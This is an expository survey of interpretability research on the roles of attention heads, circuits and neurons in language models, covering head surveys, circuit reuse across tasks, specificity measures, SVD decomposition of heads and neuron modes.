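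### Surveying a head on ordinary text

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for such surveys and uses it on attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A survey goes roughly as follows.

1. Pick a head that scores unusually high or low on some measure, such as how often it attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one.
2. Read the passages of ordinary text on which the head attends most strongly, and note which tokens attend to which.
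3. Take the pairs of tokens for which the head writes the most, and plot its queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most. Separate clusters suggest separate behaviours.
4. Split the attention scores into pairs of query and key features, as Kamath and colleagues did, to see what the head is matching.

The plots can only provide hypotheses, because the directions that vary most may not be the ones that affect attention. The method also examines one pair of tokens at a time, so it can't detect a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, and otherwise to B", which depends on how the keys compete in the softmax.

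Other researchers can now make the same checks, because the website Neuronpedia has added these displays for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

### A line-width head with three behaviours

One of the heads that Luger and colleagues surveyed came from the line-breaking circuit, where it attends from one line break to the previous one and helps compute the line width. It does this on ordinary text too, but it also attends between the parts of years and long words. For example, the model receives 1776 as the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

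The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and covered most of the passages the researchers read. Luger and colleagues are therefore fairly confident that the behaviours are unrelated. Stronger evidence would come from splitting the head into three simpler ones and showing that together they reproduce its output, which nobody has done.

Even a behaviour that looks simple can have an unexpected limit. Judging by the features involved, the year behaviour seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

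The label "line-width head" thus accurately describes what the head does at line breaks but leaves out its other behavior. Ablating the head to study line breaking would also remove whatever it contributes to the processing of years and long words. The survey shows where the head attends and what it writes, but not how later components use the result, so it doesn't establish what that contribution is.

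### An answer-selection head beyond multiple choice

None of the passages on which another head was most active contained a multiple-choice question, although the head had seemed to specialize in them. In earlier work on such questions, Anthropic had found that it matches a query for an answer with a key for correctness, then copies the label.

In the passages that Luger and colleagues examined, the head's OV circuit always copied what was stored at the attended token. Its QK circuit matched a token marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce something relevant. The passages included a sentiment-classification prompt and a dialogue between two speakers. The features differed completely between these texts, so the head might have had many separate behaviours that only looked alike.

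One test of this was to pass the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and look for other features that ended up nearby. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in a wider range of texts. These features were nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream, but the head's weights brought them together. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

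This is good evidence that the head treats different kinds of relevant content alike. If so, it reads out in the sense used for multiple-choice circuits, and its role on those questions is one case of a more general role. Luger and colleagues call this their best guess because they looked at only a handful of examples. "Relevant" is also so broad that almost any token the head attends to could seem to qualify. A more precise description would let someone predict which token the head should attend to in a new text before checking where it does.

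Surveys can also miss what a head does on rare kinds of text. Someone who had read only this head's most active passages would probably not have learned that it helps with multiple-choice questions, because ordinary text contains few of them.

### A head that avoids related places

Luger and colleagues only partly understand a third head. It attends between names of places and people, but from "Madrid" it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, even though Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi did not.

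The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of cases, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to the others. If nationality made no difference, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The weights explain the pattern. The researchers subtracted the average country vector from each country and the average city vector from each city. In the residual stream, the resulting vectors for a country and its own cities have an average cosine of 0.17. After the head maps them to queries and keys, the cosine is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for a country and cities in other countries. The head thus suppresses attention between members of the same set.

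The rule is much harder to see on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so being a different country explains only part of the original 0.87. Other passages on which the head was active had nothing to do with places. The rule may therefore describe only a small part of what the head does, even though it almost never fails on sentences built to test it.

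### When two tasks share their heads

Comparing circuits for different tasks is another way to test whether roles carry over. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the name task of Wang and colleagues with one about coloured objects. In the second task, a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 heads in GPT-2 Medium that mattered for at least one of the tasks, 25 mattered for both.

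The heads that copy names also copy colours, but the heads that direct them partly differ between the two tasks. On the name task, inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the wrong name. On the colour task, three other heads instead supply information about the object in the question, much as the content gatherers do in Chinchilla. Blocking these three heads' attention to the question reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to a random choice among the three colours.

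The inhibition heads were still active on the colour task, but they attended to all the colours, including the right one, and slightly harmed the answer. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend only to the two wrong colours. The copying heads then attended less to those colours, and accuracy rose to 81.5%. Doing the same to a head that directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to brought accuracy to 93.7%.

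The gain shows that the link between inhibition heads and copying heads works on both tasks when the right signal is present. It doesn't show that the model could solve the colour task this way by itself, because the researchers had to supply the heads with a signal marking the wrong colours. The two tasks are also similar, since both require copying one of several words. A circuit for finding a greater number, which other researchers had described in GPT-2 Small, had essentially no overlap with the name circuit.

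### Consistent but not specific

A component could also appear in two circuits because the model needs it for nearly everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and easy and hard science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every head and MLP layer affected the answer and took the top 10% as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, consists of the components that appear in at least half of these. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

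$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Specificity compares two kinds of damage. Let $\Delta_A(B)$ be the number of percentage points by which accuracy on task $A$ falls when the circuit for task $B$ is missing. Then

$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A(A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A(B).$$

A gap of zero means that losing another task's circuit hurts a task as much as losing its own circuit. Li and Subramani repeated everything with single MLP neurons in place of whole components, and estimated effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. The table gives the median reuse and the average gap.

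| Unit | Method | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

In Llama-3.2-3B, an example's circuit has 70 components, so a reuse of 88.6% would mean that 62 of them also belong to the task's circuit. For neurons, a reuse of 3.9% would mean that about 900 of nearly 23,000 do. Whole components are therefore consistent but not specific, and neurons are the opposite. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusion.

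Changing the method used to find a circuit altered its components more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components on average, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared 23%.

Li and Subramani argue that a shared component need not reflect a shared algorithm, contrary to how Merullo and colleagues and others had interpreted overlap. The warning is fair for evidence that only counts shared components, but Merullo and colleagues also examined what the shared heads attended to and wrote, and changed the signals between them. Their comparison covered only heads, whereas much of the overlap that Li and Subramani found comes from MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. One of the three shared heads attended mostly to the start of the prompt, and the other two attended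 to the important words on every task.

The Gemma results are even weaker evidence about heads. The circuits EAP-IG found in these models had about 23 components, nearly all of them MLP layers, and each model has only 26 MLP layers. Removing most of them would ruin performance on almost any task. The gap was also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits had more heads, so the finding doesn't depend on Gemma alone.

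Li and Subramani also removed only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. Removing addition's components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing its components damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The removal did little harm in the name task, but backup heads may have hidden the loss, so this is weak evidence that the removed heads had no specific role in that task.

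A component can have a low specificity gap and still keep the same role across tasks. A head that copies names on one task, colours on another and letters on a third would have a gap close to zero, although it reads out on all three. Li and Subramani measured how much components matter and for which tasks. Finding out whether a shared head keeps its role would require repeating the tests of that role on each task.

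### Splitting one head into directions

If a head has several behaviours, perhaps researchers should assign roles to its parts. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used singular value decomposition, the kind of split that Merullo and colleagues applied to OV matrices in *Talking Heads*:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each part connects the directions $u_i$ and $v_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. A mask was trained to keep as few parts as possible across GPT-2 Small while preserving the model's predictions. On the name task, about 9% of the parts were enough to reach 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model. On a greater-than task, the mask kept about 5% of the parts, but the exact-match score was only 0.33.

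Head 6 in layer 9 is one of the heads that copy names. One of its parts responded strongly to the first token of any text. Another gave positive values to names such as "Mary" and negative values to action words such as "went" and "gave". A third responded to names in general, often more strongly to the first mention than to later ones. In one prompt, its value for "Kevin" was 5.22 at the first mention and 2.07 at a later one.

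Ahmad and colleagues describe these as independent functions inside one head, but they may also be parts of a single role. A head that copies names has to distinguish names from verbs, detect which names stand out, and attend to some token, often the first, when there is nothing to copy.

How much each part of a QK matrix affects attention also depends on the other parts, because their contributions are added before the softmax. Suppose one part raises a name's attention score by 2 and another raises it by 1. Relative to another token, the name's attention grows by a factor of about 7.4 with the first part alone, 2.7 with the second alone and 20 with both.

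Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established what each direction causes. On a pronoun task, they switched the model's answer between "he" and "she" by changing the strength of a direction, which is causal evidence for that direction. They did not report a comparable test for the three parts of the name-copying head. The signal that Merullo and colleagues later isolated in the inhibition heads has better support than those three parts do, because changing its strength switched which name the next head avoided.

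### Neurons with varied triggers

Neurons seem less likely to have stable roles, since many respond to unrelated texts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that this problem comes partly from describing neurons by the texts that activate them. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. For each neuron, they traced which earlier components activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes".

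Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations on every run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, the language model simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token, and putting the simulated values back repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

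Some neurons still had several unrelated functions. Cammarata's companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks and don't need to be untangled first.

The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found in Llama keeps its role in two unrelated contexts, supporting the same name in prompts about a password-cracking tool and a Gospel. An automated description of its triggers doesn't mention the name. Across the neurons they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

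A component can change roles even if its output stays the same, though. Suppose the "John" neuron becomes active in one prompt because "John" is already the leading prediction, and in another because an earlier layer has represented the Gospel in a form that the unembedding can't read. The neuron would add the same vector in both prompts, but it would amplify in the first and read out in the second. Goodfire's modes come closer to roles because they take the neuron's inputs into account.

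These results came mostly from ordinary text, which may not include the cases that matter most. Replying to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of this research is to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. A neuron with one mode on ordinary text may have another on unusual prompts, just as the answer-selection head had a role in multiple-choice questions that did not appear in the passages where it was most active.

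### What should a role belong to?

The best argument for treating the whole head as the unit is that all its parts share one softmax. If a head's role is to select one token among several, no single part of its QK circuit does the selecting. The answer-selection head may be such a case, since Luger and colleagues think it could have one behaviour that needs many directions. Copying also needs many directions, because a head that can copy any name must be able to write any name. Methods that give every feature a single output direction split copying into many pieces.

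Directions are the better choice for the line-width head because it can write its three results along different directions, which later components can read separately. A neuron can't do this, because its output always lies along one line. Directions also fit the definitions of amplifying and rotating, which already depend on a subspace. However, researchers can choose directions in many ways, and a mathematically convenient direction may not be one that the model uses separately.

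Using neurons avoids that choice, since the model's architecture fixes what each one writes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits of MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits of features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features. Li and Subramani found that in Gemma 2 2B, such features were about as specific as neurons but were reused more, at an average of 17.3% compared with 9.4% for neurons.

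Neurons can have stable roles even if few are reused across circuits. A neuron that supports "John" would belong to the circuits only for questions where "John" matters, even if it always worked in the same way. But because reuse is low, studying one neuron usually reveals little about how a model performs a whole task. Studying a small group may reveal more. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for neurons that work together across different prompts. In one case, keeping six such neurons and four that are always active largely preserved the model's prediction when the rest of the MLP neurons in the same six layers were removed.

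The most cautious option is to define a component's role separately for each task. For example, the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium redirect copying heads on the name task and send them a noisy signal on the colour task. But roles defined this way can't be used to predict what the heads will do on a third task.

A description of a component's role can depend on what the component receives rather than on the task. For example, the inhibition heads could be described as steering copying heads away from whatever the inhibition heads attend to. This description covers both tasks and correctly predicts that forcing the inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours will help.
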